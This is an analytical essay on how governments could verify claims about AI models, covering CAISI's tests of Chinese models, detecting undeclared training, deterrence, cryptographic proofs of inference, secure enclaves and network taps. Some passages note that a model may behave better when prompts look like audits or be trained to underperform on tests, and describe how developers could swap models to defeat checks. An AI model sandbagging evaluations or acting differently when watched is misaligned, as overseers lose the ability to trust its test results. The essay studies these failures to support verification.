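Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Keeping the test private stops developers from training their models on the answers, which can inflate scores on public tests, but it also prevents Z.ai from checking whether PortBench is fair. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to test in those areas.

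Beijing has reasons to suspect CAISI's motives. When NIST announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "The report is clear that American AI dominates". CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations, but it has since published three on Chinese models. NIST's list shows no evaluation from those months that is mainly about an American model.

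Chinese experts have voiced similar suspicions about other American claims. In July, Bessent said Washington would investigate whether Chinese developers had copied American models. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said this reflected a "technological hegemony mindset", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). Zhou was responding to the copying allegation and did not dispute any test result.

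CAISI's motives matter less than they would if Z.ai's models were closed, because others can rerun the public tests and a false score would embarrass CAISI in front of its allies. Some of its findings also help the Chinese side. For example, publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. But nobody can rerun a benchmark to check Lutnick's conclusion that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous."

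Chinese institutes do not appear to have published anything comparable on American models, but they do test Chinese ones. In July 2025 CAICT, a government research institute, published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests found serious risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. American readers can therefore learn that Chinese evaluators find faults, which makes the evaluators more credible, but they often can't tell which company has to fix those faults.

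A former State Department official complains in Just Security that the international AI policy community has scrutinized American models while giving China "a free pass", and calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results "languished" inside the government. The US government may therefore know more about a Chinese model than it has published.

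### From the released version to the internal one

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report on it is dated 8 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If Japan's institute is right, that training more than doubled the model's ability to write attack code in about two months. CAISI's July report could therefore be accurate about GLM-5.2 and still be a poor guide to what Z.ai was running in-house by then.

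Z.ai also withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to complete safety evaluations and harden the model's security. During that time, outsiders depended on Z.ai's own figures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When a developer hardens a model before publishing it, the published weights may also differ from the ones its first customers used.

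A test of a released model sets a minimum for what its developer can build, but the developer may have a better model that it has not released. The test does not set even a minimum for the behaviour and safeguards of the developer's other models, because further training can change how a model behaves and a company may run its internal models without the filters that customers face.

The gap between released and internal models could widen. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American testers could still download plenty of Chinese models, but they would learn less about the ones that worry them most.

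### Signs of an undeclared model

A company can train an undeclared model in a hidden data centre or a publicly known one. Using a known one is simpler and much harder to detect from outside, because the building and its power supply look the same whatever the chips are doing. The table shows what a foreign government could learn from different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
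|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small sites, or chips inside an ordinary factory, may look like nothing special |
| Power use | Roughly how much computing a known site could do | Serving customers also takes a lot of power |
| Chip purchases | How much computing a developer could have in total | Smuggled chips and rented foreign computing do not appear in the records |
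| Staff movements | Researchers who stop publishing or gather in one place | They may have joined an ordinary commercial project |
| Whistleblowers | What a project is for and what its models can do | Few people may know, and some may exaggerate |
| Secret intelligence | Plans, messages, perhaps test results | The rival may plant false information, and an agency may be unable to show its evidence to anyone |

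Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford's Martin School, that a state can use satellites and spying to see the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investment in chips and power. But it cannot reliably learn in detail what the rival computes, so they consider checking without cooperation "of limited use" for that purpose.

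In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over trying to spot secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so their supply is easier to watch. Data centres are also becoming easier to hide, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that groups of only about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

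Suppose trade records show that Chinese companies have acquired a million advanced chips, and American analysts can locate 950,000 of them. Monitoring declared chips might show what those 950,000 are used for. The other 50,000 could be split among ten sites of 5,000, each easy to overlook. Some may also be broken or sitting in warehouses, so the gap doesn't prove that a hidden project exists. Analysts can still use it to put an upper limit on the size of such a project, as long as the million includes smuggled chips.

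That limit becomes less reassuring as methods improve. Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms could let a developer do much more with the same chips. GLM-5.3 raises a related concern, since a company that can improve an existing model by further training does not have to train a new base model.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about models and development practices. An engineer can reveal that a known data centre is training an undeclared model, which satellites cannot detect. But a foreign government cannot protect an engineer who stays in China, and interviews with a rival's staff usually need the rival's permission.

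### Why a negative is harder to prove

Plover's developer can support its claim to have a data centre in Guizhou by publishing the address, which one visit or photograph would confirm. To support the claim that it has no other data centre, it would have to account for everywhere else, and showing inspectors an empty warehouse rules out only that warehouse. The claim that it has no undeclared model is harder still to support, because a finished model is a file that fits on a few disks.

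A single discovery can disprove a negative claim, but no number of empty searches can prove it with certainty. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Even an honest company that is willing to cooperate therefore cannot prove that it has no hidden project. Empty searches can only make a hidden project less likely, and better searches do so by more.

Suppose an American analyst puts the probability of a hidden Chinese project at 20%. Intelligence agencies then carry out a search that would find such a project 60% of the time if it existed, and that never reports one that does not exist. They find nothing. The posterior is

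0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 9%.

The search has more than halved the analyst's suspicion. A weaker search would have done much less, as the table shows.

| Chance of finding a project that exists | Probability of a hidden project after one empty search | Independent empty searches needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2 |
| 60% | 9% | 4 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 |
| 10% | 18% | 31 |

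If a search has only a 10% chance of detection, finding nothing barely changes the analyst's estimate. The prior also matters. An official who began at 50% would still be at 29% after a search with a 60% chance of detection found nothing.

The last column optimistically assumes that each search has an independent chance of success. The 60% figure might instead arise because six in ten hidden projects would occupy a large building that any satellite search would find, while the other four would use small sites that no satellite search would find. In that case, the first empty search lowers the probability to 9%, and later ones leave it there. An agency in this position would do better to look for a whistleblower than to buy more photographs.

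Published estimates of the chance of finding a hidden data centre are scarce, so an official must guess the figure that matters most. A sensible precaution is to work out the answer for both a strong search and a weak one. The guess does not matter if the policy would be the same whether the answer is 9% or 18%. Otherwise, the official should find out what kinds of site the agencies would have missed before relying on the fact that they found nothing.

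### Deterrence when states see badly

Some strategists want to use observation to deter rivals as well as to learn about them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an analogue of nuclear deterrence. If one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, its rivals would sabotage the project before that state could dominate them. Each state would hold back because it knew its rivals would do this.

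AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can see the other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to be stable. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress when better algorithms can make up for having fewer of them. DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Progress may also come too fast, or in too many laboratories at once, for intelligence agencies to follow. The spying that deterrence requires could provoke the rival, which cannot easily tell an agent monitoring a project from one stealing its secrets.

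A state with poor intelligence about a rival can make two mistakes. It can miss a real superintelligence project, or it can attack a harmless project. It might, for instance, mistake chips stockpiled for a new national cloud service as preparation for superintelligence. Fear of either mistake makes the other more likely. A government that worries about acting too late has a reason to strike on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, has a reason to strike first.

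False alarms can be a serious problem even when they are rare. Suppose the 60% search from the earlier example also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no project. With a prior of 20%, an alarm would be right three times in four. If the search found only 10% of real projects, an alarm would be right just one time in three, and a state that attacked because of it would usually be attacking a rival that had no project.

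Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states need ways to tell a destabilizing AI project from ordinary use, and suggest that AI may eventually help with verification. AI Frontiers objects that such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. It still considers deterrence worth repairing by tracking more indicators, such as algorithms, talent and energy, and setting clear thresholds for action.

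Even without new tools or perfect observation, the threat of sabotage can deter a hidden project. Like the penalty for skipping a test, it only has to make the project a bad bet. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a project that nobody noticed and lose 100 if a rival found and sabotaged it. At a 60% chance of discovery it expects to lose 20, so it holds back, but at 30% it expects to gain 40. In this example, deterrence needs a detection rate above one half.

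The reply answers the worry about missed projects better than the worry about false alarms. A threat of sabotage deters only if states that hold back are much less likely to be attacked than states that don't, and each attack on an innocent project shrinks that difference. If detection is as poor as AI Frontiers suggests, a state with nothing to hide gains by giving its rival better evidence than satellites and spies can collect.

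## Proving a test result without handing over the model

A test result that Washington can check without seeing Plover's weights would be better evidence. If the developer claims that "the model we deploy passed this test", the score could be invented, or it could be real but come from a different model.

In the earlier example, safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, so a pass raises an analyst's belief from 0.5 to 0.83. That assumes the developer tested the model it deploys. Now suppose that half the time an unsafe developer manages to submit a clean model, one that passes as often as a safe model would. Unsafe developers then pass with probability

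0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575,

and the analyst's belief after a pass is only

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.575) ≈ 0.62.

The test is as accurate as before, but a pass is now much weaker evidence of safety. Even a one-in-ten chance of a swap lowers the posterior to 0.78, and if an unsafe developer could always swap, a pass would provide no evidence.

Customers of AI services have the same problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises a 70-billion-parameter model but may answer with an 8-billion-parameter one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that audits based only on a model's output often fail to detect realistic substitution. A provider can also swap models on just a few requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) treats as the hard case. The auditor in that paper has a copy of the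 advertised model for comparison, but Washington has no copy of Plover.

### The steps

A protocol for proving the claim could go like this:

1. Plover's developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string of characters that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The American testers publish a commitment to their questions and the pass mark.
3. The testers reveal the questions, and the developer runs the committed model on them.
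4. The developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced each answer. Alternatively, an evaluator whom both sides accept watches the run and signs a record of it.
5. The testers check the proofs and score the answers.
6. After launch, outsiders pick replies at random, and the developer proves that the same weights produced them.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the contents, and the person who sealed it cannot change them. The digital fingerprint described earlier already prevents changes, but it may not keep a short test question secret, because someone could guess the question and see whether the guess produces the same fingerprint. The testers therefore add a long random number to the question before they compute the fingerprint. To open the commitment, they publish the question and the number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check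 them. The developer commits to its model's weights in the same way but never reveals them, and its proofs refer to the committed weights.

As Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample*, a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". If the company sells three models as Plover, a proof tied to one commitment covers only one of them. A developer that wanted a capable model to look harmless could also give it hidden instructions to answer badly, and the proof would still be valid, because the committed weights did produce the bad answers. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) therefore has the provider commit to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing words, along with the weights.

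The developer must commit to a model before seeing the test questions. Otherwise it could train a model on the right answers and commit to that one. Lim and Yong measured a related trick. In their system, the developer commits to a whole run of the model and then proves only a few randomly chosen pieces. If the commitment automatically determines which pieces are chosen, a dishonest developer can fabricate part of the run, see which pieces come up, and start again until none of them is from the fabricated part. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. An outsider can prevent this by recording exactly one commitment and only then choosing the pieces at random.

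The outsider must insist on a single commitment for Plover as well. Otherwise, the developer could register five variants of an unsafe model and present whichever passed. If each variant has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one passes 67% of the time, and a pass raises the analyst's belief that the model is safe only to about 0.59. The developer could also refuse to continue after seeing the questions, so the parties should agree beforehand that a missed deadline counts as a failure.

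The testers' commitment protects the developer, because Washington cannot make the test harder after seeing the score. But the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it sees every question, and the testers need new ones each time. This is a serious problem for the most dangerous subjects, because a good question about cyberattacks or biological weapons may reveal what the tester's government knows. Washington could not test Plover on its classified benchmark of hacking ability without showing the questions to a Chinese company.

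### How a proof can hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual illustration has a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who suspects that they are the same. The friend shows one ball in each hand, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped the balls, while someone who is guessing is right half the time and would answer twenty rounds correctly about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

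Running a model is a very long calculation, and the checker needs a way to catch errors without redoing it. Casting out nines, an old classroom trick, does this for multiplication. To check that 347 × 28 = 9,716, divide each number by nine and keep the remainders, which are 5, 1 and 5. Since 5 × 1 = 5, the answer could be right. The wrong answer 9,816 leaves a remainder of 6, so it fails. A cheat who knows the trick could write 9,725, which is off by nine and therefore also leaves 5. But if the checker picks the divisor after the cheat has written down the answer, the check misses this error only if the checker chooses 3 or 9.

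Proof systems for AI models use the same principle with much stronger checks. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in the calculation before it can know what will be checked. Full proof systems also encode those numbers so that one false step changes most of the values a checker might sample. Solberg (2026) puts the error probability of *Sable*, a system for proving the output of language models, at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer masks the numbers it reveals with random ones, so that they contain no information about the weights.

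### What the systems can prove so far

Researchers first applied these methods to test scores in 2024. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues packaged proofs into "verifiable evaluation attestations", which showed that a model with private weights had reached a stated score on public questions. The same year, Daniel Kang and three colleagues published ZKML, which translates models into a form that general-purpose proof systems can handle. zkLLM, also from 2024, generated proofs for runs of language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes each.

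The newest systems handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Sable, also from November, works with smaller models but longer texts.

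| System | Largest model in a reported run | Time and cost | What one proof covers | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second on one chip; about 72 to 94 times the chip time of an ordinary run | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times an ordinary run | Every token of a reply, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens | No |
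| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 21 minutes on a large server without graphics chips | 5 of the 163 pieces of a run | No |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes a run | A whole run | Yes |

The time required varies widely between systems. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the largest of three GPT-2 models took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. The sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each of the fast proofs contains some of the model's weights, so Plover's developer would probably refuse to use the method.

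Checking only a sample also leaves large gaps. In Lim and Yong's test on the 70-billion-parameter model, one false piece had a 1.9% chance of being sampled. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it.

FlashProve is fast enough for a multiple-choice test. A thousand questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take less than three hours to prove on one advanced chip and about five hours to check on an ordinary server. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, but this hardly matters when the answer can be a single letter. For longer answers, Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $64 for a thousand answers of that length. However, Sable's proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

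The result of a hacking test is harder to prove because Plover might work for hours, producing far more text than either system has handled in one piece, and because its success depends on how the target network responds. Song's system does not check whether what outside tools return is true, so a developer could connect Plover to a fake network that blocks every attack and then prove, correctly, that Plover failed to break in. To prevent this, the testers would have to run the network themselves.

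The software also has to be correct. FlashProve comes with a reference verifier, the program that checks proofs, and a computer-checked argument that this verifier accepts only what the theory allows. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise an exact match between the paper, the formal protocol and the running code, so someone has to compare them by hand. A fault in the verifier could let a false proof through, which is mainly a worry for Washington. The developer's worry is that a fault in the program that makes the proofs could leak the weights.

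Neither state would want to rely on a verifier the other had written, but each could write its own from a public specification, or they could write one together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as one of the more suitable subjects for joint work between rivals. It cites the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for checking nuclear limits.

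FlashProve is still a research prototype. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

### From the tested model to the served one

Most proof systems work with whole numbers, while companies usually run their models with rounded decimals. The rounding can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. FlashProve, Sable and Lim and Yong's system therefore prove runs of a whole-number copy of the model. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time, and Lim and Yong's copy of a smaller model matches its original 85% of the time. Two of Sable's other copies scored within two percentage points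 of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but nobody has shown that the copies are equally close on dangerous tasks.

If Plover's developer tests the copy but serves the original, the proof doesn't cover the model that customers use. The developer could fix this by serving the copy instead. Solberg built software that does this. It matches the speed of a common compressed version of the model for single requests, and generates text at 79% of that version's speed for 32 requests at once.

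Song takes the other approach and checks the model as the company actually runs it, allowing for rounding. It tests random samples of the run, and its default settings tolerate a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. These defaults are meant to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model. They are too loose for a safety claim, because a developer could replace a few crucial lines of a reply and stay within them. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6 times. Song's main demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so this approach is far from ready for a model like Plover.

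Once a company can prove individual replies, outsiders need to check only a few of them. If it used a different model for 5% of its replies, proofs for 60 randomly chosen ones would expose it about 95% of the time. If it did so for 1%, the same chance of detection would require about 300 proofs. At FlashProve's cost, proving one reply in every thousand would add 7 to 9% to the company's computing bill for serving customers. An unsafe developer that expected to be caught would do better to have its real model tested, with a 20% chance of passing, and an analyst's belief that the model is safe after a pass would return to about 0.83.

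Spot checks work only if the developer cannot tell in advance which replies it will have to prove. It might recognise accounts that belong to the American government and give them the clean model, so ordinary customers should be able to demand proofs and pass them on. The developer must also learn of each check only after it has replied. Spot checks can't cover a model that the company uses only in-house, because no outsider has a reply to check.

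### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof is of little use if the test used the wrong questions. If the test covered known software flaws and Plover is good at finding new ones, the score would be genuine but the conclusion drawn from it would be wrong. For the capability claim, where a poor score counts as a pass, a proof can show exactly which prompt was used but not that no other prompt would have produced a higher score.

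A proof also can't show that the model behaved normally during the test. Plover may behave better when a prompt looks like part of an audit, as other models appear to, or the developer may have trained it to underperform on anything that resembles a test. Random checks on ordinary replies would confirm that customers get the tested weights, but those weights can behave differently outside the test.

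Existing proof methods largely do not cover two of the developer's other claims. Song's first version leaves out separate programs that screen requests, so it could not support a claim about Plover's filters. Proofs about how a company trained a model are also at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters, using 512 tokens at a time, while companies train their leading models on trillions of tokens.

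The proof also doesn't show whether the company has another model. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that checks on how companies run approved models need separate measures to account for undeclared computation. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) similarly notes that a company could evade limits on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

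### A witness who sees everything

The evaluator in step 4 can deal with some of these gaps because a person with full access can read the logs, follow up a strange answer, replace a poor question and ask the staff what they tried. The evaluator then tells Washington only whether Plover passed, how hard the team looked and what doubts remain. The developer's staff need not see the questions in advance, and the weights stay in the building.

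Washington would have to trust the evaluator, who might be bribed, threatened or fooled. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Beijing controls the evaluator, who would then pass an unsafe Plover as often as a safe one. If the evaluator only ran the fixed test, this would weaken a pass as much as a 10% chance of a swap would. After a pass, the analyst's belief that Plover is safe would be 0.78, compared with 0.83 under a proof that ruled out swaps.

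But a free investigation may catch more unsafe models than a fixed test. If an honest evaluator lets only 5% of them through, the chance that an unsafe Plover passes is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, and a pass raises belief that Plover is safe to 0.87. With these figures, the evaluator is more informative than the proof unless the chance that Beijing controls the evaluator exceeds about 17%. An analyst should prefer the proof if Beijing's ability to pressure the evaluator seems a bigger problem than the crudeness of the test.

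Evidence on how well auditors withstand such pressure is thin. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record how they use their computing power and disclose the totals. They argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. This estimate comes from the proposal's supporters and concerns computing records, which are simpler than a judgement about a model's safety.

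Beijing also has to accept the evaluator. Washington has most reason to believe someone who would suffer with the United States if the report were wrong, but Beijing would expect that person to pass on what they saw. Keeping the report short does not solve this, because the evaluator would remember more than they wrote. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. A secure enclave also avoids them in principle, but as Song points out, both sides would have to trust the maker of the chip.

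Washington would be better served by an evaluator and a proof together than by either alone. Pogorelec notes that an evaluator cannot currently confirm that the tested model is the one customers get. With a commitment, the evaluator can recompute the string from the weights in the laboratory and record it in the signed report, along with the software and permissions used in the test. Proofs of randomly chosen replies can then show, long after the test, whether customers are still getting those weights. If the developer updates Plover, the string changes, and Washington knows that the report no longer covers the model in use.

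## Using computing hardware as evidence

With a cryptographic proof, Plover's developer sees every test question. A secure enclave might avoid this. It is a protected part of a processor that can run a program privately and report which program it ran. Washington could enter its questions, the developer could enter the model weights, and neither would see the other's input. However, both would have to trust the chip and the company that made it.

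### How a chip signs a report

Engineers call the procedure remote attestation. It has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip can sign messages with the key, but its owner cannot read or copy it. The manufacturer publishes what outsiders need to check the signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program loaded into it and of the basic software underneath. This fingerprint is the "measurement".
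3. The program can add facts of its own, such as the fingerprint of a model or a test score. The chip signs these together with the measurement.
4. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program they have already inspected.

Computing hardware used as evidence is roughly like an electricity meter. The power company trusts the reading, even though the meter is in the customer's home, because the manufacturer sealed it. But the seal would give the customer no reason to accept the bill if they suspected the manufacturer of working for the power company.

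A valid report establishes only that a genuine chip ran a particular program, not that the program was a good test.

A related feature, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved system software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using it to make chips keep signed records of the code and data behind each model. In a well-designed system, the developer could not secretly delete an entry. Such records would support Plover's process claim and help show that the company had not trained a second model on the same chips.

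Several companies, including Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei, have built or announced enclaves for AI work. Britain's AI Security Institute used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls today's features a patchwork. It proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could monitor.

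### One audit from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and built a complete audit of this kind at Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). In Plover's case, the American testers would first write their questions and a program to score the answers. The enclave's own software is public, so the developer can inspect it, rebuild it and calculate what its measurement should be.

The enclave then starts up, creates a new pair of encryption keys and sends out one of them in a signed report. The developer and the testers each check the report. The developer then encrypts Plover's weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the testers do the same with their questions and scoring program. The test runs in another sealed compartment inside the enclave, which stops malicious test code from interfering with the measurements.

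The enclave releases only one overall score, with a signed statement linking it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program. It publishes this statement in a public log. Customers later use Plover through another enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and does not run if they differ. Each reply carries a signed statement of which model produced it and how that model scored. This prevents the model swap that made an ordinary test result much less informative.

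The developer might worry that the testers' secret questions could extract its confidential information. Baker and colleagues answer that the enclave can output only a pass or a fail, and can let the testers' program run the model without reading individual weights.

The Cambridge prototype used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to about a quarter of its usual size. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and answered 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversation. The table compares it with an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip, the kind companies normally use for AI.

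| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Graphics chip without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics chip, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the expense came from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the total to about five times the normal cost, far below the 72 to 94 times that FlashProve's proofs require.

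The prototype is still far from being able to test Plover. When the team wrote, enclaves on graphics chips could not split one model across several chips, as a large model requires. The three tests also used only short prompts, while a hacking test would include longer ones.

### Watching the cables

Such hardware has a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related technology. Researchers have also broken enclaves by physical attack, which Plover's developer could attempt because the machines would be in its own building. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after they sell the chip. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

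*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, assumes that neither state will trust a chip made by the other. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only how the factory treated the silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

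His design leaves the developer's AI chips alone and records what passes through the cables:

1. A small device, called a network tap, copies the traffic between Plover's servers and the outside world and computes fingerprints of it. Only the fingerprints go to Washington. The developer recomputes them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
2. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a list of what the servers were doing at each moment.
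3. At any later date, Washington picks some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The developer feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own building. The room holds two sets of computers, one trusted by each side.
5. Each set checks the traffic against the fingerprints. It then runs the declared model again on the recorded questions and compares the answers with the recorded ones.
6. If the two sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

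The developer fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic, or if the traffic it produces does not match its fingerprint. The two governments investigate if the answers do not match, or if the two sets of computers produce different results.

Baker and colleagues describe a simpler room with a single cluster of computers. The US government would supply and guard the machines, and the developer would control everything that left the room. In either design, both sides have to inspect some shared parts, though these can be very simple. Cankaya's design copies light signals with fused strands of glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

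Taps record the traffic of everything running on the monitored servers, so unlike spot checks on replies to customers, they can cover a model that the developer uses only in-house. If the developer ran an undeclared model on those servers, some of the traffic would not match the declared work.

The re-run also has to allow for rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a trusted copy of the model the same random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and measures how far the recorded tokens differ from the ones the copy predicts. Rounding alone should cause only a few small differences, while a different model should cause many.

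In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price. The connections between servers inside carry far more data, and he expects taps there would have to be introduced gradually. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device to record all traffic in and out, but leaves open which kinds of work a state should allow.

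False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of pieces of work a day. If a hardware fault caused one honest re-run in a million to fail, five million checks a day would give Washington five false alarms daily. Washington might then treat real violations as faults or accuse an honest developer. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch and test the system long enough to learn what its ordinary faults look like.

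The design also needs people or cameras to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch. A Chinese company would have to accept American monitoring equipment and occasional inspectors in its building, which is a lot to ask for evidence about one model.

### The pilots

Two companies are building systems to try these ideas. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing is working with two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month plan to test claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded.

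Lucid combines several sources of evidence. A separate small board starts before each server, checks the server's basic software and signs readings of its power use. Enclaves report which model is running, and network equipment records the amount and pattern of traffic but not its contents. Another computer compares this evidence with a signed list of the declared jobs.

The host institute will try to break the system without showing Lucid the attack plan in advance. The two agreed beforehand to publish the results even if they are bad. Lucid wants to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%, and to detect anyone moving the chips without permission. It warns that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the result will not be ready for use in a treaty.

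Neither company's account of its pilot includes results for the complete system, but Amodo has published tests of one component, which checks that a server has wiped its memory. Without periodic wipes, a developer could pass checks on its traffic and still keep a half-trained secret model in its servers' memory. To check a wipe, Washington would send a short starting value, and the server would use it to calculate enough data to fill the memory. Washington would then ask for the data at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each answer, which is too little time to recalculate it. A server that keeps answering correctly must be storing the data, so it has almost no room for anything else.

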